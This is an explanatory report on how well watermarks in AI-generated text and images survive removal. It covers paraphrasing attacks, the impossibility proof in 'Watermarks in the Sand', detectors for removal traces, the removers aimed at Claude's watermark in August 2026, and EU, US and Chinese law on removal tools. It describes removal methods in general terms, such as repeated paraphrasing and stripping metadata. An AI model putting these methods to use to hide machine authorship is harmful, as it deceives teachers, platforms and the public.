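Early tests suggested that watermarks in AI-generated text could survive paraphrasing. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, asked volunteers to try to remove the watermark from passages by rewriting them. The detector still found the watermark when given 800 tokens on average, with false alarms limited to one in 100,000. It could do so because the volunteers had reused enough of the original phrases. Paraphrasing by the AI models of the time also weakened the watermark without erasing it.

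Watermarks held up less well in two 2026 studies. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested another watermark on text from two language models. After a third model paraphrased the text, the share of marked texts detected fell to 34.9% for one model and 57.0% for the other. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three watermarks, including an open-source version of SynthID-Text. Paraphrasing removed all the marks initially detected for two of the watermarks, and 98.3% of them for SynthID-Text.

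Those last figures are limited evidence because they come from repeated paraphrases of only five to nine texts per scheme. The detectors in Tamim and Khan's experiment had missed the other 70% to 83% of the marked texts before anyone edited them, possibly because the texts were too short or too predictable. In their 2023 tests, Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 98.4% of marked passages of about 200 tokens. Tamim and Khan's results are consistent with WaterPark, a much larger benchmark they cite, in which one pass through ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for all ten watermarks tested.

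None of these tests used Claude's watermark. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and accepts that a complete rewrite will remove it. It adds that a text may no longer count as AI-generated once every word has changed. That is reasonable when a person rewrites the text, but much less so when another AI does it in seconds.

Attackers and defenders are both still improving their methods. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes rewriting software that was trained against known watermarks but also removed unfamiliar ones, with very little loss of quality. It also reviews ways to forge a watermark, which could make a person's writing look like a chatbot's. Defenders have developed watermarks and detectors that tolerate more editing. *AliMark* (2026) puts the watermark into whole sentences, and its detector tries splitting and rejoining sentences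 in case a paraphraser has rearranged them. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) proposes a detector that looks for stretches of text where the watermark has survived up to eight rounds of paraphrasing.

The threat of forgery is also a reason to restrict who can use a detector. Some forgery methods learn from a detector that scores each sentence, so making such a detector public could help forgers. Anthropic currently offers detection of its text watermark only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, the police, news media, universities and independent researchers, and plans to widen access. For now, a student accused on the basis of a watermark may have to rely on someone else to run the test.

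### A limit on every watermark

Even well-designed watermarks have some of these weaknesses. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with realistic computing power cannot erase it without making the text or image significantly worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge the quality of a response. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and that a long enough series of these changes can reach the whole range of good responses.

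The proof starts from the requirement that a useful detector rarely flag unmarked work, which means marked responses can make up only a small share of all the good responses to a request. An attacker who keeps making random changes, and rejects any that lower the quality, eventually reaches a response unrelated to the key. The detector is then no more likely to flag it than any unmarked text. The attacker doesn't need the key or need to know which watermark the company uses.

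The result covers more than paraphrasing, because the attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning. For example, a student handing in a chatbot's essay can change its points, as long as the new version would get the same grade.

The theorem's practical importance depends on whether its two assumptions hold. The first, that an attacker can judge the quality of an output, is plausible because checking an answer is usually easier than writing one, and a language model can do the checking. The second, that an attacker can change an output without making it worse, is harder to defend. It fails for a mathematical problem with one correct answer in one required format, since any change would spoil the answer. But such an answer cannot carry a watermark either, so the exception doesn't help defenders of watermarking much. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as AI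 models improve.

They also tried the attack on three text watermarks. For the green-word scheme, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 judged the original texts only slightly better than the altered ones. But the theorem doesn't show that removal is quick or takes little compute. A version of the attack that other researchers later ran on images was so slow that they could process only part of their collection.

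A "weak" watermark, which resists only a specified range of changes, can still make cheating more expensive or inconvenient and help AI companies keep machine-written text out of their training data.

### The traces that image removers leave

Someone who removes the watermark from a fake photograph wants it to pass as an ordinary picture. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, tested whether six removal programs achieve this. For each program, they trained a separate detector on clean images and images the program had processed, then set the detector's threshold to flag about 1% of clean images. Every detector caught at least 99% of its program's output. A single detector trained on all six programs caught 97.6%.

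They then ran five of the programs on 150 watermarked images each and checked whether the watermark was gone, the picture was still close to the original, and the detector missed the traces of removal. Only one of the 750 results met all three conditions.

One program erased the watermark from only one of its 150 images, and another changed all but six of its images too much. The programs that otherwise worked failed mainly because they left traces. According to the published counts, 317 of the 750 images lost their watermark without being changed too much, which is how researchers usually define a successful removal, but the detectors found traces of removal in 316 of them.

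Evennou and Kijak (2026), in *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, independently reached a similar conclusion, though with lower detection rates. They trained one detector on the output of four removal programs, applied to two watermarks. When set to wrongly flag 1% of clean images, it caught between 67% and 99.8% of the processed ones, depending on the program. At 0.1%, it caught between 25% and 82%. Evennou and Kijak argue that programs which remove watermarks well tend to damage the picture, which makes the removal detectable. This trade-off isn't dependable, because the program hardest to detect still erased one of the two watermarks from 98% of the images.

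A detector like this would raise many false alarms on a large website. Evennou and Kijak point out that at the stricter setting, a site handling a million images a day would flag about 1,000 clean ones. If another 1,000 of the million had been through a removal program, the detector would catch between 250 and 820 of them, so more than half of its alarms would be false. It could be useful for choosing which pictures to examine more closely, or for checking a small number of prominent accounts, but an alarm alone would not be enough evidence to punish anyone.

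### New removers, ordinary editing and text

Most of these detectors were trained on examples from the program they were trying to catch. Evennou and Kijak also tested theirs on programs left out of its training. It still did well on the two that left the heaviest traces, but it caught only 13% and 37% of the output of the two that left lighter ones. Goonatilake and Ateniese do not claim that their detectors would work on an unfamiliar program. Someone who buys a widely sold remover is therefore easier to catch than someone who writes a new one and keeps it private.

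Sharing a picture can also make the traces harder to detect, because websites often recompress uploaded images. Goonatilake and Ateniese found that recompression cut detection to 70% for one program.

An attacker can target the trace detector as well as the watermark, which is why Evennou and Kijak advise defenders to keep their detectors private. Goonatilake and Ateniese altered images specifically to get past a detector, and 99.97% of them did. A newly trained detector then separated those images from clean ones perfectly. The contest between radar detectors and the police devices for finding them is similar, but retraining software is far quicker than replacing police equipment.

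Even a correct detection shows only how a picture was processed, not why. In *RemTraceNet*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to recognise 23 kinds of processing from about 100 examples each. The detectors caught 83% to 88% of the processed images on average while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. But 12 of the 23 kinds were signal or geometric transformations, a group that includes many common edits. Resizing a picture for a website may leave the same trace as resizing it to damage a watermark. AI retouching software raises a similar problem. When Goonatilake and Ateniese lightly processed clean images with the kinds of AI technique that removers use, their detectors wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 4% of them.

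Goonatilake and Ateniese proved that, in an idealised model, a program could remove a watermark without leaving traces. It would replace the detail that carries the watermark with new detail that follows the same statistics as clean images, so no test of the image could reveal the removal. They don't know how to build such a program for a real image generator. When they tried to steer an existing remover towards cleaner results, all 30 of its images failed. In 26, the watermark was gone but the detector flagged the processing, and the other four still had the watermark.

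These findings may not apply to text. The detectors rely on statistical irregularities among hundreds of thousands of pixels, and an essay has a few thousand words at most. A paraphrased essay may still sound like a chatbot, but AI-text detectors test for that, and they make mistakes. If the paraphrasing model also adds a watermark, its output will carry the new mark, as a translation by Claude does. The developer of a removal tool can avoid this by using a model that adds no watermark.

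### What a ban could add

A ban on supplying watermark removers would be least effective for text. It could cover programs sold for that purpose, such as the removers that appeared after Claude's watermark, but general-purpose chatbots can also remove watermarks by paraphrasing. A ban limited to tools whose primary purpose is removing watermarks would exempt those chatbots, as it should, because most people who ask for a paraphrase aren't hiding anything. The ban would mainly stop people who want a one-click product and wouldn't think of asking another chatbot.

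Removing an image watermark without spoiling the picture takes more specialised software, so a supply ban has more to target. The ban would probably work like the one on DVD-copying programs, which took commercial products off sale while free code stayed online. Five of the six programs that Goonatilake and Ateniese tested are already public. Keeping the rest out of app stores could still help, because a weak watermark is useful as long as most people don't bother to remove it.

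Traces could make it easier to enforce a ban on using tools that remove image watermarks. An investigator who found traces would have a reason to look for better evidence, such as the original file with its watermark intact or a receipt for the removal tool. With text, investigators would have no such starting point, and prosecutors would usually need a confession or the user's chat history.

Any ban would also affect the people who build detectors. They need a remover's output to learn its traces, and the easiest way to get it is to run the program. Goonatilake and Ateniese couldn't run their sixth remover because its code wasn't public, so they relied on images its developers had released. If a supply ban had no exemption for research, scientists could not legally share removers with one another. They would have fewer programs to train detectors on, and detectors already do poorly on cleaner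 programs they haven't seen.

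## Do EU and US laws forbid watermark removers?

No EU or US federal law specifically bans making or sharing a program that strips AI watermarks. The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce, and California has a similar law for pictures, video and sound, but neither applies to someone who only writes a remover. China bans the supply of such tools. Bills in Congress would restrict removal, but the one that would ban removers doesn't cover text.

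### The removers of August 2026

The AI Act's marking duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. That month, Anthropic announced that it was watermarking Claude's text worldwide. Ansh Aneja, a developer in Tokyo, built a remover on the day of the announcement, according to IT之家's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting. Guillaume Meyer released his free program, Watermarks Remover, a few days later. *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the first version took Meyer about five hours.

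Meyer's project had over 4,500 stars on GitHub by August 13 and more than 14,000 by August 19. Dellinger (2026), in *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude's AI Text Watermark*, put the figure above 15,000 and counted thousands of forks, which are copies that other developers make to modify. A star is more like a bookmark than a download, so star counts don't show how many people used the program. Aneja claimed 8,500 users within a day, but Business Insider could not verify this.

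There was even less evidence that the tools worked. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026) reported on August 13 that they often only deleted metadata or hidden characters. Claude's text watermark lies in the choice of words, so deleting hidden characters leaves it intact. Removing it takes substantial rewriting, which Meyer admitted his program could not yet do. By August 19 he was describing a version that also reworded the text, but he did not guarantee that it removed the watermark. Nobody outside Anthropic could check, because the company had not released a detector.

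Some people who used these programs in the first weeks probably handed in or published text that still carried the watermark. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a law on removers covers a tool that is sold as a watermark remover but doesn't work. A test based on marketing would cover it, while a test based on what the tool does might not.

It is now easier to check whether removers work on Claude's text watermark. A researcher with access to Anthropic's text detector could test them, but most of the removers' users still can't, because the detector is open only to eligible organisations and some companies that must check their own Claude output. In early December, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, although the mark may be unreliable on six of the older ones. Anyone can use a separate free tool to look for Claude's provenance metadata in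 a file.

### Article 50 regulates the companies that mark

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. A provider is a company or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The marks must be robust "as far as this is technically feasible", given the cost and the state of the art. Providers that break this rule risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

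Edwards notes that these duties do not apply to Meyer. Konrad Kollnig, a law and technology researcher at Maastricht University, also told Business Insider that the Act does not seem to forbid making or sharing removers. A European Commission spokesperson responded that AI companies' marks should withstand both common edits and deliberate attacks, and that providers should assess removal as a threat.

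A working remover does not put Anthropic in breach of the AI Act either. Edwards points to the feasibility limit in Article 50(2) and to the EU's code of practice, which asks companies to prepare for plausible attacks and frequently update their threat assessments. The Act therefore obliges AI companies to keep up with watermark removers but does nothing to slow the removers' development.

The code is the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission's AI Office published in June 2026. Signing it is voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission, and Anthropic has signed. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with Article 50, while other companies must prove that their own methods are adequate.

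Signatories must use at least two kinds of mark for most content. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that one is enough for free-form text because it cannot carry metadata. Someone who strips the metadata from an image may still leave its watermark in place, but text has no second mark that would remain.

The code also addresses removal directly. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, quotes a commitment by signatories to keep existing metadata, as far as is feasible, when their systems transform somebody else's content. Signatories must also use their terms to prohibit customers from intentionally stripping metadata. A broader early draft recommended that the terms prohibit people from altering or removing watermarks, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Under the final wording, as these summaries describe it,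 a company could apparently honour the code without forbidding its customers to remove a text watermark.

Some removers might fall under Article 50 for another reason. Dmitri Roussinov, a computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde, told Business Insider that a tool that uses AI to rewrite text may have to mark the new text. The remover would then have to replace Claude's watermark with its own, which would defeat its purpose. Giving the program away would not exempt the developer, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source AI does not cover Article 50.

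A developer could reasonably reply that Article 50(2) exempts AI systems that do not substantially alter the user's input "or the semantics thereof", and that a good remover keeps the meaning. A regulator could answer that replacing most of the words is a substantial alteration. The Act's wording does not clearly favour either reading. Roussinov's argument would not apply to a program that only deletes metadata, because such a program generates nothing.

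### What EU law requires of the person using a remover

Article 50 separately requires people and companies that use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, notes that the duty for text does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

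An advertising agency that strips the watermark from a deepfake and posts it unlabelled would breach this duty. The breach is the missing label, so a regulator would not have to prove that the agency used a remover. But a novelist who removes a watermark from a chapter breaks no rule in Article 50. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, points out that even a novel written entirely by AI needs no label.

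Claude also marks some text that the law exempts. Providers don't have to mark the output of an AI system that only assists with standard editing, and the Commission gives grammar correction as an example. Anthropic applies its watermark at the level of the model, which cannot distinguish a correction from a full draft. Stan therefore thinks the watermark ends up on text that legislators meant to exempt. Anyone who removes it from a proofread email removes a mark that the AI Act never required, which weakens the case for punishing every removal.

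### Do Anthropic's terms forbid removers?

Kollnig thinks Anthropic's terms do not seem to forbid making or sharing a remover. Edwards also finds no clause that directly addresses this, but thinks the ban on bypassing Anthropic's protective measures could be read to cover removal.

Kollnig's reading seems more natural for a person who only writes the software. The clause appears in a list of ways to abuse Anthropic's services, alongside spreading malware and overloading them with traffic. A remover works on text that Claude has already produced, and its developer may never run it. Edwards's reading is more plausible for a subscriber who gets an essay from Claude and then strips the watermark. Anthropic could settle the question by naming watermark removal in its terms.

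Anthropic's usage policy covers some of the same conduct more clearly. It forbids customers from impersonating a human by presenting Claude's output as human work. This would apply to a customer who used a remover for that purpose, and also to one who reworded the text by hand.

These rules bind only people who have agreed to them. A developer can write a remover without a Claude account, though Edwards thinks Meyer probably has one. Anthropic could suspend his account or sue him for breach of contract, but Edwards doubts it would want the bad publicity. Suspending him would also do little to stop a free program that others have already copied thousands of times.

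### Why American copyright law fits badly

Section 1201, the US ban on circumvention tools, covers programs that defeat access controls or copy controls. An AI watermark is neither, because anyone can open, read and copy a watermarked essay without the watermark's key.

Section 1201 is also hard to apply to watermark removal because it lets the copyright owner authorise circumvention. Anthropic's terms assign any rights in Claude's output to the customer, so the person who removes the watermark will often be the only person who could object to its removal.

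Section 1202 of the same title looks more promising, because it protects information attached to a work. It covers "copyright management information", such as the title, the names of the author and owner, and the terms of use. A claim for removing this information has several elements:

- The defendant removed or altered the information intentionally.
- Neither the copyright owner nor the law authorised the removal.
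- The defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal copyright infringement.

The section also forbids people to distribute a work if they know that someone has removed the information from it and have the same knowledge about infringement.

Claude's text watermark would probably fail the first requirement, because it names no author, owner or licence. The link to infringement is also missing in most cases. A student who strips the watermark from a chatbot's essay is hiding the use of AI, which is not copyright infringement. The US Copyright Office does not register material that a machine produced without enough human authorship, so there may be no copyright to infringe.

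Provenance metadata has a better chance of protection. If a photographer attaches a signed C2PA record that gives their name, a company that deletes it to use the picture without paying could well be liable, provided it knew, or had reason to know, that the deletion would help with infringement. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose software for property listings dropped the metadata from their pictures. A federal appeals court ruled for the company because the photographers had not shown that it knew this would lead to infringement. The same requirement protects the makers and users of ordinary photo editors.

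Section 1202 does not ban supplying removers. The maker of a remover could be liable only for helping customers break the law, and the Supreme Court's Cox decision has narrowed that kind of liability for copyright infringement. Anti-hacking laws are also a poor fit, since someone who rewrites a document on their own computer hasn't broken into anything. Edwards suggests that section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act might be used, but doubts that making a remover is illegal hacking.

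### California's duties for AI companies and platforms

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start to August 2, 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. The act covers providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These providers must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems produce, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation.

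SB 942 requires the hidden mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". The marking duty covers only images, video and audio, although Edwards describes the act as covering AI-generated text. Claude's text watermark is therefore a response to the European rule.

The act covers removal only by businesses. A provider that licenses its AI system must require the licensee to keep the marking function working. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled this function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. From January 2027, AB 853 will also forbid large online platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data or digital signatures from what people upload, as far as technically feasible. The ban applies to data that follows a widely adopted standard, so it should protect C2PA metadata but may not cover a company's own secret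 watermark.

AB 853 also restricts websites that host AI models for download. From January 2027, they may not knowingly offer a generative system that fails to mark its output as the act requires. A host would have to refuse an image generator with no watermark, but it could still offer a program that strips watermarks from other generators' images. The rule may also be hard to satisfy, because Fábrega and colleagues report that all known watermarks for downloadable models are trivial to remove and that nobody knows whether a better one is possible.

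An earlier California bill, AB 3211, would have banned software companies and online services from offering tools designed to remove watermarks from AI-generated content. The Assembly passed it in 2024, but it died in the Senate at the end of the session. Edwards notes that the law California did adopt has no criminal provisions for individual developers such as Meyer.

### The COPIED Act

Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced the COPIED Act in 2024 and again in April 2025, with much the same rules on removal. The US Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025), the later version (S. 1396), would require companies that sell generative AI tools to let users attach provenance information and to make any provenance information they attach hard to remove.

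Ordinary people could not knowingly remove or tamper with provenance information "in furtherance of an unfair or deceptive act or practice" in commerce. A seller who stripped this information from an AI-generated picture and sold it as a real photograph would probably violate the rule. A student who did the same for a school project probably would not, because no commerce is involved. Someone who lost the information by taking a screenshot would not violate it either, because the removal must be knowing and serve a deception.

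Platforms with at least $50 million in annual revenue or 25 million monthly users would face a stricter rule. Except for some security research, they could not remove provenance information or separate it from the content, even if they deceived nobody. The bill does not limit the ban to knowing removal, so a social network could be liable if its software automatically discards metadata when compressing a picture. California's rule for platforms is more lenient because it covers only knowing removal and takes technical feasibility into account.

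The bill's only research exception would let platforms remove provenance information when necessary and proportionate for research into their own security. University researchers have no exception, but they have less need of one because a laboratory test of a watermark isn't a deceptive commercial practice. The exception may not cover a platform that wants to test how well another company's watermark survives, since that research may not improve the platform's own security.

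The COPIED Act would not ban the supply of removers, and it may not protect text watermarks. It would ban removing "content provenance information", meaning machine-readable information that documents the origin and history of content, including text. Claude's watermark gives a clue to a text's origin but not its history. The bill also defines watermarking, but uses the term only in its provisions on standards and research.

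### The AI Labeling Act

Senator Brian Schatz's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), a US Senate bill, would require providers to put both a visible label and a machine-readable mark on realistic AI-generated content, and would forbid large platforms from removing the machine-readable mark. It would also ban deliberately making, importing or offering to the public a tool for removing the required marks, if the tool met one of three tests. These tests are based on those in section 1201, but each is narrower.

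| Test | Section 1201 | AI Labeling Act of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Primarily designed or produced for circumvention | Also promoted for removal, with intent to deceive a third party or a substantial likelihood of doing so |
| Other uses | Only limited commercially significant purpose besides circumvention | Only limited commercial or expressive purpose besides removal, and promoted for removal |
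| Marketing | Knowingly marketed for circumvention | Knowingly marketed for removal, with intent to deceive a third party |

Under this bill, a tool's design alone would never make it illegal. Its supplier would also have to promote or market it for removal. This protects photo editors and other general software, even programs that are very good at destroying marks. Sellers could also easily reduce their risk by describing a remover as an image enhancer, though prosecutors could still use other evidence of promotion, such as paid influencers or messages to customers.

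The bill would not have stopped the removers aimed at Claude's text, because it defines digital content as images, video and audio. It leaves text to a working group that would recommend good practice. Some of the August tools also claimed to clean pictures, so the ban could apply to that function. If Congress added text, Meyer's program could be at risk under the test about other uses, because its name alone promotes removal. That test doesn't mention deception. Meyer could answer that the program has an expressive purpose, as a protest against treating authorship as all or nothing.

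Apart from its rule for platforms, the bill has no general ban on removing a mark. It would forbid knowingly adding false provenance information to deceive someone. It would also forbid concealing or assisting the circumvention of a required mark by knowingly distributing unmarked AI content for financial benefit. Someone who removed the label from a fake video of a politician and posted the video for free would apparently break neither rule, though the company that sold the remover might be breaking the law.

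The research exemption does not match these bans well. The bill forbids offering removal tools to the public but doesn't generally forbid individuals to remove marks. The exemption lets a researcher acting in good faith remove, add or tamper with a mark to test or improve marks and detectors, but it does not mention making or sharing removal tools. A separate exception for libraries and educational institutions expressly excludes tools. Researchers who publish a remover's code would have to argue that they had not promoted it for removal, although their paper would have to explain what it does. The temporary exemptions from section 1201 also omit making and sharing tools, and this gap would most affect people who train detectors on the output of removers.

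The US Attorney General, state attorneys general, and any AI provider or platform harmed by a violation could sue. Damages could reach $2,500 for each tool or offer, or $25,000 for each violation, and a court could triple them for a repeat offence within three years. The DMCA sets the same upper limits for circumvention and for removing copyright information. These sums are small for a successful company, so an order to stop selling would matter more. Courts could issue such orders but could not impose a prior restraint on protected speech. The developer of a free remover would probably invoke that limit, since a US court accepted in the DeCSS case that code is a form of speech.

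### How other bills treat removal

In the survey by Fábrega and colleagues, all seven documents that forbid removal also require AI companies to mark their output. Only two documents with that requirement, SB 942 and the AI Act, had become law by January 2025. Neither contains a general ban on removal, so all seven bans had failed or stalled. Most of the rejected bills in the sample lapsed when a legislative session ended, so their failure doesn't prove that legislators opposed banning removal.

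The COPIED Act's requirement of deception arguably limits its ban much as Ohio's condition about purpose does. Fábrega and colleagues warn that even with such a condition, it can be hard to tell accidental from deliberate removal.

Much of the wording in the 43 documents would make a removal ban hard to apply. Five bills use the word "watermark" without defining it, so it may be unclear whether a logo, a metadata tag or a statistical pattern counts. Only SB 942 and AB 3211 mention how anyone would detect a hidden mark. Without a detector, people could not tell whether a file contained a mark they were forbidden to remove. Banning only knowing removal would protect many of them, but it would also make the ban harder to enforce.

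The bills are also vague about robustness. Ten of the documents address how hard a mark should be to remove, but none specifies which kinds of editing it must survive. An image watermark may survive cropping but not compression, or the reverse. A strict removal ban would cover more everyday edits if a company chose a more fragile mark.

Many bills also require AI systems to mark everything they produce. Very short or predictable answers can't be marked, so a missing mark would not prove that someone removed it. Fábrega and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear how officials would prove a violation. The First Amendment is a further obstacle in the United States. Louisiana's governor cited it in vetoing a bill that would have required disclosure of AI in certain content, a milder rule than a ban on software.

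| Text | Who may not do what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers may not leave generative AI output unmarked | Applies since August 2, 2026, with a transition period for older systems |
| EU code of practice | Signatories may not intentionally strip existing metadata when their systems transform content, and must forbid customers to strip it | Voluntary, published June 2026 |
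| US Code, title 17, section 1201 | Nobody may supply tools for defeating access or copy controls | In force, but a poor fit for AI watermarks |
| US Code, title 17, section 1202 | Nobody may remove copyright information while knowing, or having reason to know, that this will aid infringement | In force |
| California SB 942 and AB 853 | Large AI providers may not leave images, video or audio unmarked, and large platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data | Provider duties since August 2, 2026, platform duties from January 2027 |
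| California AB 3211 | Software companies and online services may not offer tools designed to remove watermarks | Failed in 2024 |
| COPIED Act | Nobody may knowingly remove provenance information to further a deceptive commercial practice, and large platforms may not remove it except for research into their own security | Introduced in 2024 and again in April 2025 |
| AI Labeling Act of 2026 | Nobody may offer tools promoted for removing required marks from images, video or audio, and large platforms may not remove machine-readable marks | Introduced in 2026 |

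## What has China's ban on label-removal tools achieved?

China forbids people to remove the labels on AI-generated content, and since September 1, 2025 it has also forbidden anyone to supply tools for removing them. The ban covers text as well as pictures, video and sound. In June 2026, sellers were still openly offering removers for a few yuan, and a newspaper bought some and found that they worked. Regulators have punished some sellers but have not published how many, and their large enforcement totals include many other offences.

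### What the rule forbids

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and three other government bodies issued the ban in March 2025 as Article 10 of their labelling measures. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in AGORA's translation, prohibits anyone from "maliciously" deleting, altering, fabricating or concealing a label, or providing tools or services for others to do so. The measures don't define "maliciously" or include a primary-purpose test to separate label removers from ordinary photo editors.

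Article 18 of the 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", a legal term for AI-generated media, already banned the use of technical means to delete, alter or conceal a label. It does not mention tools or require malice. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a 2026 study by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, explains that the 2025 measures add detail to those provisions without replacing them. Someone who removes a label for a harmless reason might therefore still break Article 18.

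Chinese law distinguishes two kinds of label. People can see or hear an explicit label, such as a notice on a picture or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. AI companies must add one where their output might confuse the public. Every AI-generated file must also have an implicit label, which is a note in its metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the company whose service made it. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the size of visible labels and the format of the metadata.

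The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, explained in February 2026 that many small and medium-sized platforms lack the skills for watermarking, so the regulators settled for metadata (his article is translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*). Using metadata made compliance easier, but the hidden label is easy to lose, since even a screenshot removes it.

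Users also have a lawful way to get content without a visible label. Under Article 9, an AI company may supply it on request if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling. The company must keep a record for at least six months, and the implicit label must stay in the file. According to the OCPL study, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has turned this exception into a paid feature. Its image and video generator Jimeng puts a visible mark on output unless the user pays, which gives people who don't want to pay a reason to look for a removal tool.

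The measures set no penalties of their own. Article 13 leaves regulators and the police to apply whatever other laws cover the conduct. Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations* had already noted the lack of specific penalties in the draft. A seller can easily learn that the trade is illegal, but would find it harder to learn what the punishment would be.

### Removers on open sale

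*几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026) describes the best evidence on the supply ban, a test by the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. Searching a second-hand marketplace for phrases such as "AI anti-detection tool" brought up dozens of products, mostly priced at 1 to 10 yuan (less than two dollars). Another seller had put its removers inside an app that looked like a teleprompter and cost 19.8 yuan a month.

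The newspaper bought two of the tools and subscribed to the app. It used AI to make pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them on several social platforms, all of which labelled them as AI-generated within ten minutes. When it ran the same pictures through the removers and posted them again, the labels did not appear. The platforms also failed to label a processed picture that had originally carried a visible AI mark. Within days, the fictitious jewellery shop had followers, and someone had asked how to buy the earrings.

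These crude tools rewrote the metadata and roughened the smooth textures typical of AI pictures. A technical expert told the newspaper that a proper hidden watermark would survive this, and another pointed out that the national standard reserves metadata fields that can expose tampering. But platforms mostly scan the metadata for keywords, because examining the pixels of every picture would cost too much and slow uploads. Removal tools can therefore stay cheap until platforms check more thoroughly. Yu's article confirms that the rules do not oblige platforms to detect AI content.

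On April 30, 2026, the CAC launched a four-month campaign that explicitly targeted label-removal tools and tutorials on removing labels. By late June, officials had punished a batch of tutorial authors and sellers, according to 尹, but the newspaper gave neither the number punished nor the penalties. The newspaper ran its test less than two months into the campaign, so the result doesn't show how many removers were left at the end.

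The OCPL study, from about the same time, also found paid removal services on the shopping site Taobao and free programs on GitHub. Some AI companies offered watermark-removal features that could erase the visible labels on their own pictures.

Some sellers, hoping to avoid liability, describe their products as tools for making duplicate pictures look different. Chen Qiugu, a lawyer consulted by the newspaper, thought that advertising a tool for "removing AI" or "anti-detection" clearly takes it beyond general photo editing. Chen added that in serious cases, a seller who knows that customers are committing fraud or faking evidence could be guilty of assisting online crime. On this reading, whether the ban covers a tool would depend partly on how it is advertised, but that test is a lawyer's opinion and does not appear in Article 10.

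### Action against platforms and unlabelled posts

Regulators have published much more about their action against AI companies and people who post unlabelled content. On April 28, 2026, the CAC announced that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI content effectively. They were Jimeng, the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad) and Maoxiang, an app for creating virtual characters. According to Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026), the authorities summoned, warned and penalised those responsible and ordered them to fix the problem, but gave no details. It is therefore unclear whether the order was related to Jimeng's paid unmarked output. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists the Cybersecurity Law among the laws the products had broken, which shows how regulators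 can use other laws to make up for the measures' lack of penalties.

Other actions dealt with far more people. The CAC's February 2026 action against unlabelled posts also covered invented stories and impersonations of public figures, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). The campaign that began in April had two phases. 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) gives the results of the first, which focused on AI services. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) covers the second, which focused on harmful content. The table also includes an earlier campaign, reported in The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

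| Action | Main targets | What officials counted |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025, before the supply ban | AI products that broke various rules | Over 3,500 products |
| February 2026 | Unlabelled and deceptive AI posts | 13,421 accounts and over 543,000 items |
| April 28, 2026 | Labelling by three ByteDance products | No fines or other figures published |
| First phase, results published July 2026 | Unregistered AI services, poor safety checks, weak labelling | Over 14,000 AI products, 6 million items, 26,000 accounts and 1,300 AI goods taken off sale |
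| Second phase, results published September 2026 | False, violent or vulgar AI content, impersonation, harm to minors | Over 2,400 websites and apps, 5.61 million items and 49,000 accounts |

None of these totals includes a separate figure for removers. The 1,300 AI goods probably included some, since the campaign had named removers as a target. The deleted posts are even less useful for measuring removers, because the author of an unlabelled post may never have added a label.

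### What 960,000 deletions can show

The OCPL study compares the 960,000 items that one CAC campaign cleared in two months with the more than 130 million videos that people in China upload each day. At that rate, people would upload about 7.8 billion videos in two months, or more than 8,000 for every item cleared.

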